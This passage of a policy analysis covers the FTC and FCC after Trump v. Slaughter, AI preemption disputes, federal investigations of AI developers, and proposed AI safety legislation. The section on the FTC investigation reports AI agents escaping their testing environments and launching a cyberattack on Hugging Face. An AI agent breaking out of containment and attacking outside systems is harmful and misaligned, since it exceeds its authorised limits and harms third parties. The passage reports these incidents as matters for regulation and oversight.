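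| The commissions' powers | The majority noted that the Court normally removes an invalid protection and keeps the rest of the statute, though this question was not before it. | The FTC keeps its statutes, rules and orders. |

The majority also did not say whether a President can directly dismiss lower officials. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists this among the questions the ruling may have reopened. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the language was "exceptionally broad" and included no exception for the civil service. Separately, the administration had moved in 2026 to reduce job protections for tens of thousands of policy-related positions, some at independent agencies. Staff usually continue investigations when a commission's majority changes, so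 making staff easier to dismiss could end cases that a change of commissioners alone would not.

### The party cap without protected members

The cap on members from one party never required a President to appoint anyone from the other, but members already in office could stay as long as they were protected from dismissal. The minority seats therefore depended on both the cap and the removal protection, and only the cap remains.

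Trump dismissed the FTC's Democrats and did not replace the SEC's when they left. The FCC still has one Democrat, Anna Gomez, and the law does not protect her from dismissal either. If Trump dismissed Gomez now, the FCC would fall below its quorum and could not act until he filled another seat. Once it has a third Republican, it will no longer need her for a quorum.

A commission without minority-party members has no one to publish a dissent. Ajit Pai, Brendan Carr and Andrew Ferguson all used dissents to argue for positions that their majorities later adopted, and companies learned from those dissents which decisions might not last.

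Empty minority seats may also slow the next change of party control. In January 2025 Ferguson, Carr and Mark Uyeda were already commissioners, so Trump could immediately put them in charge of the FTC, FCC and SEC. A Democratic President who inherited a commission with only Republicans could dismiss them all on the first day, but that would leave the commission with no members. The law on temporary appointments does not cover members of commissions like these, so replacements would ordinarily need Senate confirmation. The President could instead keep the Republicans and threaten to fire them unless they voted as instructed. That might work for withdrawing a policy statement, but it would be an awkward way to run an ambitious enforcement program.

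A President who empties the other party's seats can therefore gain control faster and slow the start of a successor from that party, who would have no sitting commissioner from their own party to name as chair.

### Accountability and durability

The best argument for the ruling is that policy should change when voters choose a new President. Roberts wrote that when officials use power badly, people should know "whom to blame—and whom to fire". *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter* (Caruso, 2026), published by the Pacific Legal Foundation, a libertarian law firm, described the protected commissioners as officials who made policy and brought cases with no meaningful check on their power. The FCC's record gives this argument some support. Biden waited 32 months for a majority there, so for most of his term the agency could not adopt the broadband policy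 he had campaigned on.

Protection from removal also did little to make contested policy last. The FCC reversed itself on net neutrality without any President dismissing a commissioner. In 2021 the FTC withdrew its 2015 statement on unfair competition while *Humphrey's Executor* was still law. Sotomayor wrote that the FTC's priorities had shifted with each administration since George W. Bush's, though she meant this as evidence that Presidents already had enough influence.

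The opposing argument is that independence gave decisions time, which some of them needed. The sponsors of the FTC in 1914 wanted "a continuous policy" that did not depend on who occupied the White House. The wait of more than a year that Devins and Lewis measured gave pending cases time to reach final judgment. The Ripple case showed that a new majority cannot undo a final judgment by agreement with the defendant. A President who can dismiss members may not have to wait for a majority if a member of his own party is already on the commission. He can also dismiss members of his own party who vote against his wishes, so policy can change mid-term as well as after an election.

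Commission votes may also become less useful for predicting whether a decision will last. Companies could see from the 5–0 votes on the FTC's false-claims cases that members of both parties accepted the theory, but a 2–0 vote by two Republicans is no evidence of what Democrats would do. If commissions keep operating without minority-party members, companies will have to judge whether a decision will last from its basis in statute and from what courts have held.

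Even now, a new President cannot reverse every commission decision. He can replace the commissioners but not the judges who issue final judgments, and his appointees must still go through the full procedure to repeal a rule and defend the repeal in court. The ruling matters most for decisions that can be undone with only a vote or a phone call, such as policy statements, open investigations and pending lawsuits. These were always the easiest to reverse, and a President can now have them reversed in his first week.

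## The FTC and FCC on AI in 2026

On December 11, 2025, six months before the Supreme Court ruled in *Slaughter* that he could fire FTC members at will, Trump signed Executive Order 14365. The order aims to replace state AI laws with a "minimally burdensome" federal framework. A President cannot cancel a state law by order, so he told several agencies, including the FTC and FCC, to look for ways to do it under the statutes they enforce.

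Trump's order required the FTC's chair to issue a policy statement explaining when Section 5 overrides state laws that require companies to change the "truthful outputs" of AI models. It also required the FCC's chair to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. Each task had a 90-day deadline. At a Senate hearing six days after the order, FCC chair Brendan Carr promised to open the proceeding and said he was "open-minded" about the result, according to FedScoop's *Brendan Carr says FCC will be ‘open-minded’ on Trump order* (2025). He also suggested that the FCC was not an independent agency and would not deny that Trump was his boss.

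### Steering as deception

The FTC missed its deadline by almost four months. On July 1, 2026, two days after the *Slaughter* ruling, it voted 2–0 to publish a proposed policy statement and gave the public until July 31 to comment.

The FTC (2026) based the proposal on ordinary deception law. A company that sells an AI system tells customers, explicitly or by implication, that the system works and suits certain tasks. Reasonable customers then expect its answers to be objective and accurate. If the company distorts the answers to serve an ideological aim without telling customers, it may be deceiving them in violation of Section 5.

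Suppose a developer sells software that ranks job applicants by predicted job performance, and adjusts the rankings so that men and women score equally on average. An employer that bought it for its accuracy could say the developer had misled it about what the rankings measured. The developer could answer that the unadjusted rankings were less accurate because they repeated past discrimination. To decide between them, the FTC would need a standard for an undistorted ranking. Chatbots make this harder because their developers shape every answer through training, and nobody sells an unshaped version for comparison.

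The theory is strongest when a company has made an explicit promise, such as IntelliVision's claim of zero bias. An implied promise of neutrality is harder to prove, since the FTC would have to show what reasonable customers understood and that the steering mattered to them. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) objected that the commission had not identified anyone who was deceived. Ferguson and Holyoak had made a similar complaint about the Rytr case. A policy statement does not accuse anyone, so the FTC does not need to identify a victim, but a lawsuit based on it would need evidence that customers were likely to be misled.

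Critics object on First Amendment grounds that the FTC would have to decide which answers are true and which are ideological. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, joined comments asking the commission to withdraw the proposal. In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) argued for the group that the government "may not install itself as the arbiter of truth". Techdirt relied on two Supreme Court decisions. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Court gave video games the same protection as books and films. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), it said that the government may not override a private company's editorial choices to achieve what officials consider a better balance of views.

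The FTC's best reply is that the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial claims. If a company advertises a neutral chatbot and secretly builds a partisan one, the commission can punish the advertisement without judging any of the chatbot's answers. That reply is much weaker if the product itself is the only evidence of a promise, because the FTC would then be objecting to the answers. Ferguson has himself raised First Amendment objections to the Rytr order and the Snap complaint.

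### Preemption without a preemption clause

The executive order called on the FTC to provide a theory of deception and to explain why state laws must give way. Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly* reported that, under the proposal, companies that "alter or steer" their models to comply with state legislation risk federal enforcement. The FTC's main example was Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, a 2024 law against discrimination by AI systems. The FTC argued that federal law preempts such a statute by implication wherever the two conflict.

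Courts find implied preemption of this kind when a company cannot obey both laws or when the state law obstructs Congress's purpose. The FTC's theory makes the first hard to show. If the violation is *undisclosed* steering, a company could comply with both laws by adjusting its model to satisfy Colorado and telling its customers. The commission could still argue that Colorado's law obstructs the purpose of Section 5. But Congress wrote Section 5 to stop businesses from cheating consumers, and a state law against discrimination does not obviously interfere with that.

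*The Federal Trade Commission After Trump v. Slaughter* (Branch, 2026) lists further problems. The proposal concedes that the FTC Act has no clause expressly preempting state law. Under part of the act, its remedies add to state remedies rather than replace them. The FTC's own rule on business opportunity sales, which it used against the online-store schemes, is by its own terms not intended to displace state laws unless they directly conflict with it. Courts also presume that Congress did not mean to override the states in areas they have traditionally policed, including consumer protection. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court held that agencies have no special authority to decide preemption questions unless Congress delegates it.

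These objections probably defeat the preemption claim in most courts. Since *Loper Bright*, judges would also interpret Section 5 themselves. The statement could still have some effect. A company facing a Colorado lawsuit could cite it, as could the Justice Department task force that the same executive order created to challenge state laws. A cautious company might also avoid adjustments that could attract the FTC's attention.

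Branch sees the proposal as an early sign of how *Slaughter* will change the FTC, since its members now know that the President can dismiss them. The timing fits, but the commission was carrying out an order from December 2025, and its Republican members had followed White House AI policy before the ruling, as in the Rytr case. Branch's more useful point is that a progressive majority could use the same claim of implied preemption against state laws that it considers too weak.

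The statement was still a proposal on August 25, when Branch's article appeared. Even a final version would be easy to undo, since a new majority could withdraw it by vote and no Democrat took part in adopting it. Informal guidance is even less durable. Branch notes that the FTC has deleted two earlier posts on AI, one warning about exaggerated claims and the other about fairness. The proposal's least novel point, that a company must not lie about how neutral its product is, has the best chance of lasting.

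Techdirt draws a comparison with 1978, when the FTC proposed limits on advertising sugary foods to children on television. The Washington Post's editorial board mocked the agency as a "great national nanny", and Congress cut back its powers. A commission that stretches Section 5 can lose authority that later majorities would have wanted.

### The FCC and state AI laws

The FCC had begun considering preemption of state AI laws before the executive order. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the FCC to consider whether those laws interfere with the agency's work under the Communications Act. That September, the commission asked for public comment on the question in a proceeding about obstacles to building communications networks. The most likely legal basis was section 253 of the act, which lets the FCC override state requirements that prevent a company from offering telecommunications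 service.

Twenty-three state attorneys general replied that the FCC had no authority to preempt state AI laws. Anna Gomez, the commission's only Democrat, largely agreed. FedScoop reported that at the December hearing she called the FCC's authority "very dubious" because the Communications Act does not mention artificial intelligence and Congress has not passed a federal framework that state laws could conflict with.

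The critics have the better argument. Section 253 might preempt a state rule that stopped a telephone company from using AI to run its network, but a law about hiring software or chatbots has little to do with whether anyone can offer telephone service. A federal disclosure standard for AI models would extend the FCC's authority even further, because the FCC would be regulating developers it has never supervised. Carr's commission also faces the limit on preemption that let California keep its net neutrality law.

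The FCC's request for comments does not displace any state law. The FCC would first have to adopt a rule and defend it in court. The FTC's preemption claim is weak, but its statute at least covers AI companies.

### The investigation of AI developers

While the FTC was collecting comments on its proposal, Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, had escaped testing environments and carried out cyberattacks, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. In one case, OpenAI's agents looked for weaknesses in Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and code, and then launched a large-scale attack on it. Zweifel-Keegan blames improper sandboxing, meaning OpenAI had not properly isolated the agents from outside systems.

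On September 25, at a Reuters event in Austin, Ferguson said that a developer who instructs an agent to run a cybersecurity test should be liable if the test leads to a real hack. Zweifel-Keegan reports that Ferguson objected to describing agents as if they were people, which he saw as a way for companies to avoid responsibility. Ferguson argued that when a person tells a tool to do something and it does, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" He also said that "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan concludes that companies will need detailed logs showing who authorized a task and what limits applied. That may be prudent, but a conference remark is not binding, and a later chair could have different priorities.

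Five days later the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over risks to consumers. Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) described this as the first official US regulatory action on rogue AI agents. The agency also planned to seek information from METR, a research group that tests AI systems. According to the Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers*, Anthropic and OpenAI had used METR to investigate their incidents, so it probably has relevant evidence.

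On October 14 the FTC sent civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena, to Anthropic and OpenAI. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, reported that each demand was more than 50 pages long and asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. A person familiar with the investigation told Curi that the FTC would send demands to third-party AI organizations later and planned to make top executives testify. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas and declined to say more, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. By early December the agency had not announced a complaint or settlement.

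The FTC uses civil investigative demands like these to seek evidence of a possible violation, while the orders it sent to seven chatbot companies in 2025 were for a study. One commissioner can sign a demand if the commission has adopted a resolution authorizing the investigation. A company can ask the commission to narrow or cancel the demand. If the company refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a judge to enforce it.

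The legal basis is Section 5, and the documents the FTC requested suggest two possible cases. One is a deception case, which marketing materials and privacy policies could support. The agency would compare a company's safety claims with its own records, as it did against DoNotPay and IntelliVision with votes from both parties.

Records of incidents and safeguards could support an unfairness case. The FTC has long used the unfairness test against companies that failed to take reasonable steps to protect customers' data, and a federal appeals court accepted that approach in *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), after hackers breached a hotel company. An AI case would extend that approach, because the company's own software would have carried out the breach and many of the people harmed would never have been its customers. Section 5 protects consumers generally, so the lack of a customer relationship may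 not defeat the case. But the FTC would have to show substantial injury to consumers, not only to another technology company.

Section 5 suits these incidents better than criminal law in one respect, because the FTC does not have to prove intent. At a Senate hearing in the same week as the FTC's announcement, the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm testified that hacking laws are poorly equipped for autonomous agents, Zweifel-Keegan reported. The main federal statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires a person to access a computer intentionally, and a company that carelessly let an agent escape may not have had that intent.

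Curi reported that a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI on the day the FTC sent its demands, alleging that the company violated consumer protection laws by misleading users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. Their case does not depend on what the FTC decides, and the commission's preemption theory would not affect it, because the states are not asking OpenAI to distort its answers.

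### Promises at the White House

On September 29, the day before the FTC confirmed its investigation, leading AI executives met Trump at the White House and agreed to set voluntary standards, signing what Ruberry (2026), in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, called a self-regulatory accord. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under Biden, dismissed the agreement, calling self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure", and called on Congress to help regulate AI (ABC News, *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*, 2026).

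Zweifel-Keegan argues that the FTC can enforce the commitments, and this follows from Ferguson's position that existing consumer protection law already covers AI. A company that breaks a public promise may be deceiving people who relied on it. The FTC has used this approach before, including against companies that falsely claimed to follow voluntary agreements on transferring personal data from Europe.

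To use deception law against a company that breaks a promise, the FTC must show that the promise mattered to consumers, which is easier for a promise about their data than for one about how the company tests unreleased models. It is also hard to show that a company broke a vague promise, such as one to develop best practices, because the company decides what those practices are. A company can usually withdraw a voluntary promise for the future, too. So the FTC could punish a company that falsely claims to follow the standards, but it could not use deception law to make a company adopt them or to strengthen a weak standard.

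Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for more safety regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions so they can agree on limits to AI development. In Austin he said it was too early for new laws, and that if existing ones prove inadequate, lawmakers should not listen only to the established companies.

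On October 4 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Ferguson and the director of national intelligence, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) lists four leaders and notes that the body has no statutory authority. Days later, Curi wrote, the force responded to what it called Anthropic's "fraudulent" use of government systems by announcing that all AI companies must immediately report and fix security incidents. The force has no statute under which to penalize a company that ignores this requirement. The FTC does have legal powers, and its chair now helps lead a White House body that deals with the companies his agency is investigating.

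### The same majority, a different direction

The FTC's decision to set aside the Rytr order and its confirmation that it was investigating AI developers came nine months apart. Republicans held every occupied seat throughout that period, so a change of party cannot explain the difference.

Ferguson could reasonably say that his legal view did not change. In the Rytr case he objected to holding a toolmaker responsible for what its customers might write. In the 2026 incidents the developer was itself the user, and the agents it instructed attacked someone else's computers. Under either decision, the tool's user is responsible. Zweifel-Keegan adds that Ferguson had been skeptical of applying consumer law to AI before anyone had shown harm, and the Hugging Face attack caused harm. On this view, a commissioner's written opinions are a better guide to what the commission will do than party is.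 Ferguson's opinions would also suggest that the FTC will be slower to act if a customer rather than the developer directs an agent to do something illegal.

Politics is a competing explanation. Trump has repeatedly called fears about AI a hoax, Reuters reported, but he has also said that the government can use existing laws against AI companies that cause harm. Ferguson took the same position. Since *Slaughter*, a chair who pursued the industry against the President's wishes could lose his job, so the White House probably supports the investigation, or at least tolerates it. The timing is some evidence that the FTC acted on its own initiative. CBS News reported that the agency opened the investigation in the summer, before the White House meeting, and an FTC official told Reuters that Ferguson had concerns about the companies before the Hugging Face attack. But the official had reason to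 present the agency as ahead of events.

Opening an investigation is also weak evidence of the direction enforcement will take, because majorities of both parties have done it. In July 2023, when Khan was chair, The Washington Post reported that the FTC had sent OpenAI a 20-page demand about data security and false statements by ChatGPT about real people. No public complaint followed. If the 2026 investigation leads to an unfairness case over poorly controlled agents, Republicans will be using a theory closer to the Rite Aid case than to anything they have supported so far, whereas a deception case about marketing would continue what both parties have done since 2021.

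How long an action lasts also depends on its form. An open investigation is the easiest kind to abandon, and the FTC can close one without a public vote. A settlement in which a company promised to test its agents safely for 20 years would be harder to undo. If the companies expect a later commission to ask for more, they have a reason to want any settlement to come from the current one.

### Who holds the seats

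| | FTC | FCC |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | Andrew Ferguson (chair), Mark Meador | Brendan Carr (chair), Olivia Trusty |
| Democrats | None | Anna Gomez |
| Empty seats | 3 | 2 |
| Pending nominee | Chris Mufarrige, Republican | Danielle Thumann Severs, Republican |
| Party split if the Senate confirms the nominee | 3–0 | 3–1 |

Trump nominated Mufarrige, the FTC's head of consumer protection, to the commission in November, after withdrawing the nomination of David MacNeil, the chief executive of the car accessories company WeatherTech. The Senate held a hearing on December 1. Godoy notes that during Mufarrige's tenure the agency has sued Uber, Amazon, Live Nation and Dollar General over alleged deception, and has demanded information from Walmart, Uber and others about personalized pricing. His record suggests that he would also support false-claims cases against AI companies. His arrival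 would bring the commission from two members to three, so one member could no longer block a vote by disagreeing.

Severs is a senior counsel to Carr. Democrats on the Senate Commerce Committee refused to consider her unless Trump also named a Democrat, and in particular renominated Gomez, whose term expired in June. The law lets Gomez stay until the end of 2027, according to *NASA and FCC Nominations Advance Out of Committee Despite Democratic Boycott* (Smith, 2026). Democrats made similar demands in 2025 over Trusty, and the Senate confirmed her without a Democratic counterpart. Gomez's position is more precarious this time, because with Severs in office Carr would no longer need Gomez for a quorum.

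Democrats boycotted the committee's vote on November 18, citing a committee rule that requires at least one senator from the minority party for a quorum. All 15 Republicans attended and approved Severs 15–0 anyway. Mollenkamp (2026), in *FCC pick advanced by Senate Commerce after Democratic boycott*, explained that the committee had adopted no rules for the current Congress and was using those from the previous one, so it is unclear whether the minority requirement still applies. Democrats could ask for a ruling on the Senate floor.

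Each side accused the other of inconsistency. Ted Cruz, the committee's Republican chair, said that no law requires the Senate to pair nominees, and recalled that in December 2024 the committee, then led by Democrats who had just lost an election, advanced eight of Biden's nominees. Democrats quoted Cruz's own 2014 statement that senators who had lost their seats should not confirm controversial nominees. Ben Ray Luján, a Democrat, objected to Severs's testimony that she did not work on media issues. He said that documents released under the Freedom of Information Act showed her working on commitments that Skydance, a media company, made to win the FCC's approval of its merger with Paramount.

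Thom Tillis, a Republican who is leaving the Senate, may be a bigger obstacle. He is blocking two of Trump's nominees, apparently including Severs, according to *Tillis Blocks Two of Trump’s Biggest Nominees in Last Days in Office* (Rashid, 2026). One senator can usually only delay a nomination, since a simple majority can force a vote. But delay may be enough, because the Senate normally returns unconfirmed nominations to the President when a session ends, and Democrats take control in January.

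Maria Cantwell, the Democrat whom Smith expects to lead the Commerce Committee, could then refuse to hold hearings for Republican nominees until Trump names Democrats, but she cannot put a Democrat on either commission without him. Luján has said he expects the committee to call Carr to testify, and he did not rule out a subpoena. Democrats will therefore be able to question the commissioners and block new nominees, but Republicans will still cast most of the votes on both commissions.

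A standoff over nominees would do Trump little harm at the FTC, where two Republicans make a quorum and can stay until the Senate confirms their successors. At the FCC, it could stop the agency's work, including any rule to preempt state AI laws, if Gomez leaves before the Senate confirms anyone else.

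## Whether AI safety rules need a statute

From January 2027, Democrats in Congress can question commissioners, block nominees and try to pass laws, though a law needs Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Whether an AI safety law is worth the effort depends on how much the commissions can already do and whether statutes outlast commission decisions.

### The case for existing powers

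Commissions can act faster than Congress. The FCC asked the public about AI and robocalls in November 2023 and used a 1991 law to rule on cloned voices less than three months later. In 2026 the FTC sent demands to Anthropic and OpenAI within months of their agents' attacks on outside systems. By September members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). In late November Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, described federal legislation as largely stalled.

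A broadly worded law can also cover technology that didn't exist when it was passed. Congress banned deceptive practices in 1938, and the FTC needed no new law to act against a company that sold a chatbot as a lawyer.

Ferguson has made the fullest argument for relying on existing law. The Record's *FTC’s Ferguson tells lawmakers agency won’t regulate AI until after problems occur* reported that he told the House Appropriations Committee in May 2025 that "we see how things go and then we address problems as they arise". He argued that AI changes so quickly that a rule would be out of date by the time regulators understood what they were regulating. In 2024 he warned that a "knee-jerk regulatory response" would entrench the largest companies and drive developers abroad, according to The Star's *Factbox-How Trump's new FTC chair views AI, Big Tech* (2024).

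Ferguson described the method in a September 2025 speech on antitrust (FTC, 2025). Enforcers identify specific conduct, gather evidence that it is hurting people, and design a remedy for that conduct alone. He conceded that this would not catch every competition problem, but preferred it to the "costly dragnet effect" of regulating in advance. At a Senate hearing in April 2026, he said that the compliance costs of a rule begun under Biden on AI and pricing would have been "staggering", according to Kelley Drye's *FTC Oversight Hearing*.

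Ferguson does not want the FTC to fill the gap itself. At the same hearing he said it should not "become the general all-purpose AI regulator" (Hughes, *US FTC shouldn't be lead AI enforcer, Chairman Ferguson says*, 2026). At his confirmation hearing he had called a "grand regulatory framework for AI" a matter for Congress (Akin Gump, *Senate Commerce Committee Questions FTC Nominees on Regulating AI*, 2023). His disagreement with people who want a statute is therefore mostly about timing, because he thinks Congress should wait until existing law proves inadequate.

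### Where Section 5 stops

Waiting works best when harm is small and reversible. If a company sells a useless "robot lawyer", the FTC can stop the sales and sometimes recover money. Ferguson's speech was about competition, where a delay costs consumers money but a later case can often restore the market. If a model helps someone build a biological weapon, a later case cannot undo the harm.

Section 5 lets the FTC act before harm occurs, because the unfairness test covers practices "likely to cause" injury. Waiting for proven harm is partly Ferguson's policy, and a later chair could act earlier. That chair would still face limits. The injury has to fall on consumers, but some of the most dangerous uses of a model may take place inside the developer's offices, before the model is sold. A deception case needs a misleading claim or omission, so a company that promises nothing about safety is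 harder to charge. The FTC generally cannot seek a penalty for a first violation, and Section 5 does not let it require developers to test a model or get approval before releasing it.

Cases also take time. Rite Aid stopped using its facial recognition system in 2020, and the FTC announced a settlement with the company in December 2023. METR found in November 2026 that the length of software task a model can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months, which would be about ten doublings in three years.

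The dispute with Ferguson is over whether existing law can be shown to be inadequate before someone is badly hurt. The investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI may answer that question. If the FTC finds that a company was careless in isolating its AI agents, but that the damage fell on another technology company and no consumer suffered substantial injury, it would have evidence of a danger but no clear legal case. By Ferguson's own standard, that would be a reason for Congress to act.

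Since *Slaughter* let the President dismiss FTC commissioners at will, relying on Section 5 has had another drawback. Lawyers at the firm Wiley wrote in the Law360 article *FTC's Changing Model Raises Questions About Its Mission* that greater presidential control makes FTC enforcement more responsive to changes of administration. Safety work such as building secure test environments takes years to plan, and a company will invest less in it if the legal pressure may end after an election.

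### Amodei's proposals and the charge of capture

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has pressed Congress for a statute that would bind his own company. His June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares slow-moving political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet a neighbor. He proposed mandatory testing for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

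In November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, listed five principles for legislation:

- Developers would have to assess the risks of their models.
- Outsiders would test the models and audit the developers.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's.
- Speed limits would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their successors without human direction.
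- The government would help control the pace of development at the frontier.

He suggested making companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, and giving the government power to block risky training. He rejected a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

None of the five would fit easily under Section 5. The FTC could require audits or outside evaluators in a settlement with one company, but an industry-wide limit on how fast companies use AI to build AI would need a statute, because it has nothing to do with misleading customers.

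David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term describes an industry bending regulation to its own advantage, as an established company might do here by supporting rules that smaller rivals could not afford. Terry (2026), in the National Review post *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described the reception outside Anthropic as "chilly", though the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had backed Amodei's September call for a slowdown.

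Sacks's charge of regulatory capture has some force. Amodei writes that Anthropic has already taken voluntary steps toward all five principles, so a law based on them would cost Anthropic less than it would cost competitors that have not. Companies may also want antitrust exemptions to agree on limits, which Ferguson finds suspicious. But capture is an objection to particular provisions, and drafters can address it by exempting small firms, as the main House bill does. A speed limit on the most advanced models would, if anything, help companies trying to catch up. The charge also doesn't settle whether the risks are real, because a company can profit from a rule the public needs.

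### The bills in Congress

The most detailed proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which three Republicans and three Democrats introduced in the House on July 23, 2026. It went to two committees that day, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). In the sponsors' announcement, from Rep. Obernolte's office, Republican Erin Houchin cited an advanced AI system that had escaped its developer's testing environment that week and argued that such incidents should not stay "behind closed doors".

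The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office sets out duties that grow with the developer's size. All developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations would have to publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents, including loss of control and theft of model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Large developers, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly independent audit. The largest, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would need a licensed outside organization to assess them continuously.

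The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, defined by harms such as at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. Companies could face penalties of up to $1 million a day for most violations and $10 million for defying an emergency order.

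The bill gives these jobs to the Commerce Department and the US Attorney General, not the FTC. Federal officials could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk only through emergency orders, so a future FTC could not use that risk as grounds for a similar restriction in a settlement.

Other proposals are less complete. In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, wrote a narrower bill that would require certain developers to report to the Secretary of Commerce, according to his office's *AI Incident Reporting Act*. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework on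 catastrophic risks. The same day, a House Democrat released a draft that would make it easier for injured people to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January expires, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it in the next one. Stanton reports that Democratic leaders want to pass a bill then but may get a cold response from the White House.

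### Four laws that faltered

Supporters of a statute assume that it would last. Several recent laws on technology have been less solid than that.

In April 2024 Congress passed a law that would ban TikTok from US app stores unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it by January 19, 2025. The Senate vote was 79–18, and the Supreme Court upheld the law unanimously two days before the deadline. On his first day back in office, Trump ordered the Attorney General not to enforce it. The law allowed a single 90-day extension for a sale already in progress, but Trump kept renewing his order for about a year, until a deal in January 2026 left ByteDance with just under 20% of the US business.

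Companies that kept carrying TikTok risked a penalty of $5,000 per user, or about $850 billion for its roughly 170 million American users. But only the Attorney General could sue, and she wrote to Apple and Google promising not to. They put the app back in their stores in February 2025. The statute still had an effect, since ByteDance probably would not have sold without it. But for a year those companies relied on one official's letter, despite an act of Congress and a unanimous Supreme Court ruling upholding it.

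The Take It Down Act of May 2025 requires platforms to remove intimate images posted without consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. The House passed it 409–2. Prosecutors can charge people who post the images, but only the FTC can act against a platform that ignores requests. Days before Trump signed the act, Ferguson told lawmakers that priorities such as this one "require meaningful investments" in the agency, according to Mintz (2025). MLex's *Ferguson says US FTC needs more resources to enforce intimate deepfakes law* reported that he also asked for technical infrastructure. Mary Anne Franks, whose organization campaigns against such images, warned that platforms close to the administration might feel free to ignore complaints. A later chair could also weaken the 48-hour duty by assigning few people to enforce it.

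Colorado's 2024 AI act would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI in decisions about jobs, loans and housing. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and urged lawmakers to revise it. They postponed its start from February to June 2026, then replaced it with a narrower law before it took effect.

The European Union kept its AI Act but delayed the hardest part, the duties for high-risk systems such as software that screens job applicants. These duties were due to start in August 2026. An amendment that took effect on July 27 moved them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready.

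These four cases were chosen because they went wrong, so they cannot show how often statutes fail. The securities fraud laws of the 1930s and the robocall law of 1991 have lasted for decades. But the failures follow two patterns. In Washington, enforcement depended on one federal official or agency. In Colorado and Europe, lawmakers left two years or more between passing the duties and applying them, and companies used that time to lobby against duties that nobody yet relied on.

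### An incident-reporting duty in five forms

An FTC majority might require AI developers to tell the government within 15 days when a model escapes a test environment or someone steals its weights. What a later majority would have to do to end that duty depends on its legal form.

| Legal form | Who must report | What it takes to cancel the duty | How to weaken it without canceling it |
|---|---|---|---|
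| FTC consent order | The company that signed | A commission vote, if the company agrees | Stop checking compliance |
| Policy statement | Nobody | A commission vote | Ignore it |
| FTC rule | All covered developers | A new rulemaking, usually more than a year, then lawsuits | Bring no cases |
| Statute only the FTC can enforce | All covered developers | A new act of Congress | Bring no cases |
| Statute state attorneys general can also enforce | All covered developers | A new act of Congress | Persuade the states to bring no cases too |

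**Consent order.** The FTC could include a reporting requirement in a settlement with a developer it had investigated. Its data security orders already make companies report breaches to the agency, often within 30 days. But the order would not bind competitors, and the company would probably want to be released from it. The company could agree to end the requirement and waive its right to notice, as Rytr did, so at the FTC's present size two votes would be enough to end it within weeks.

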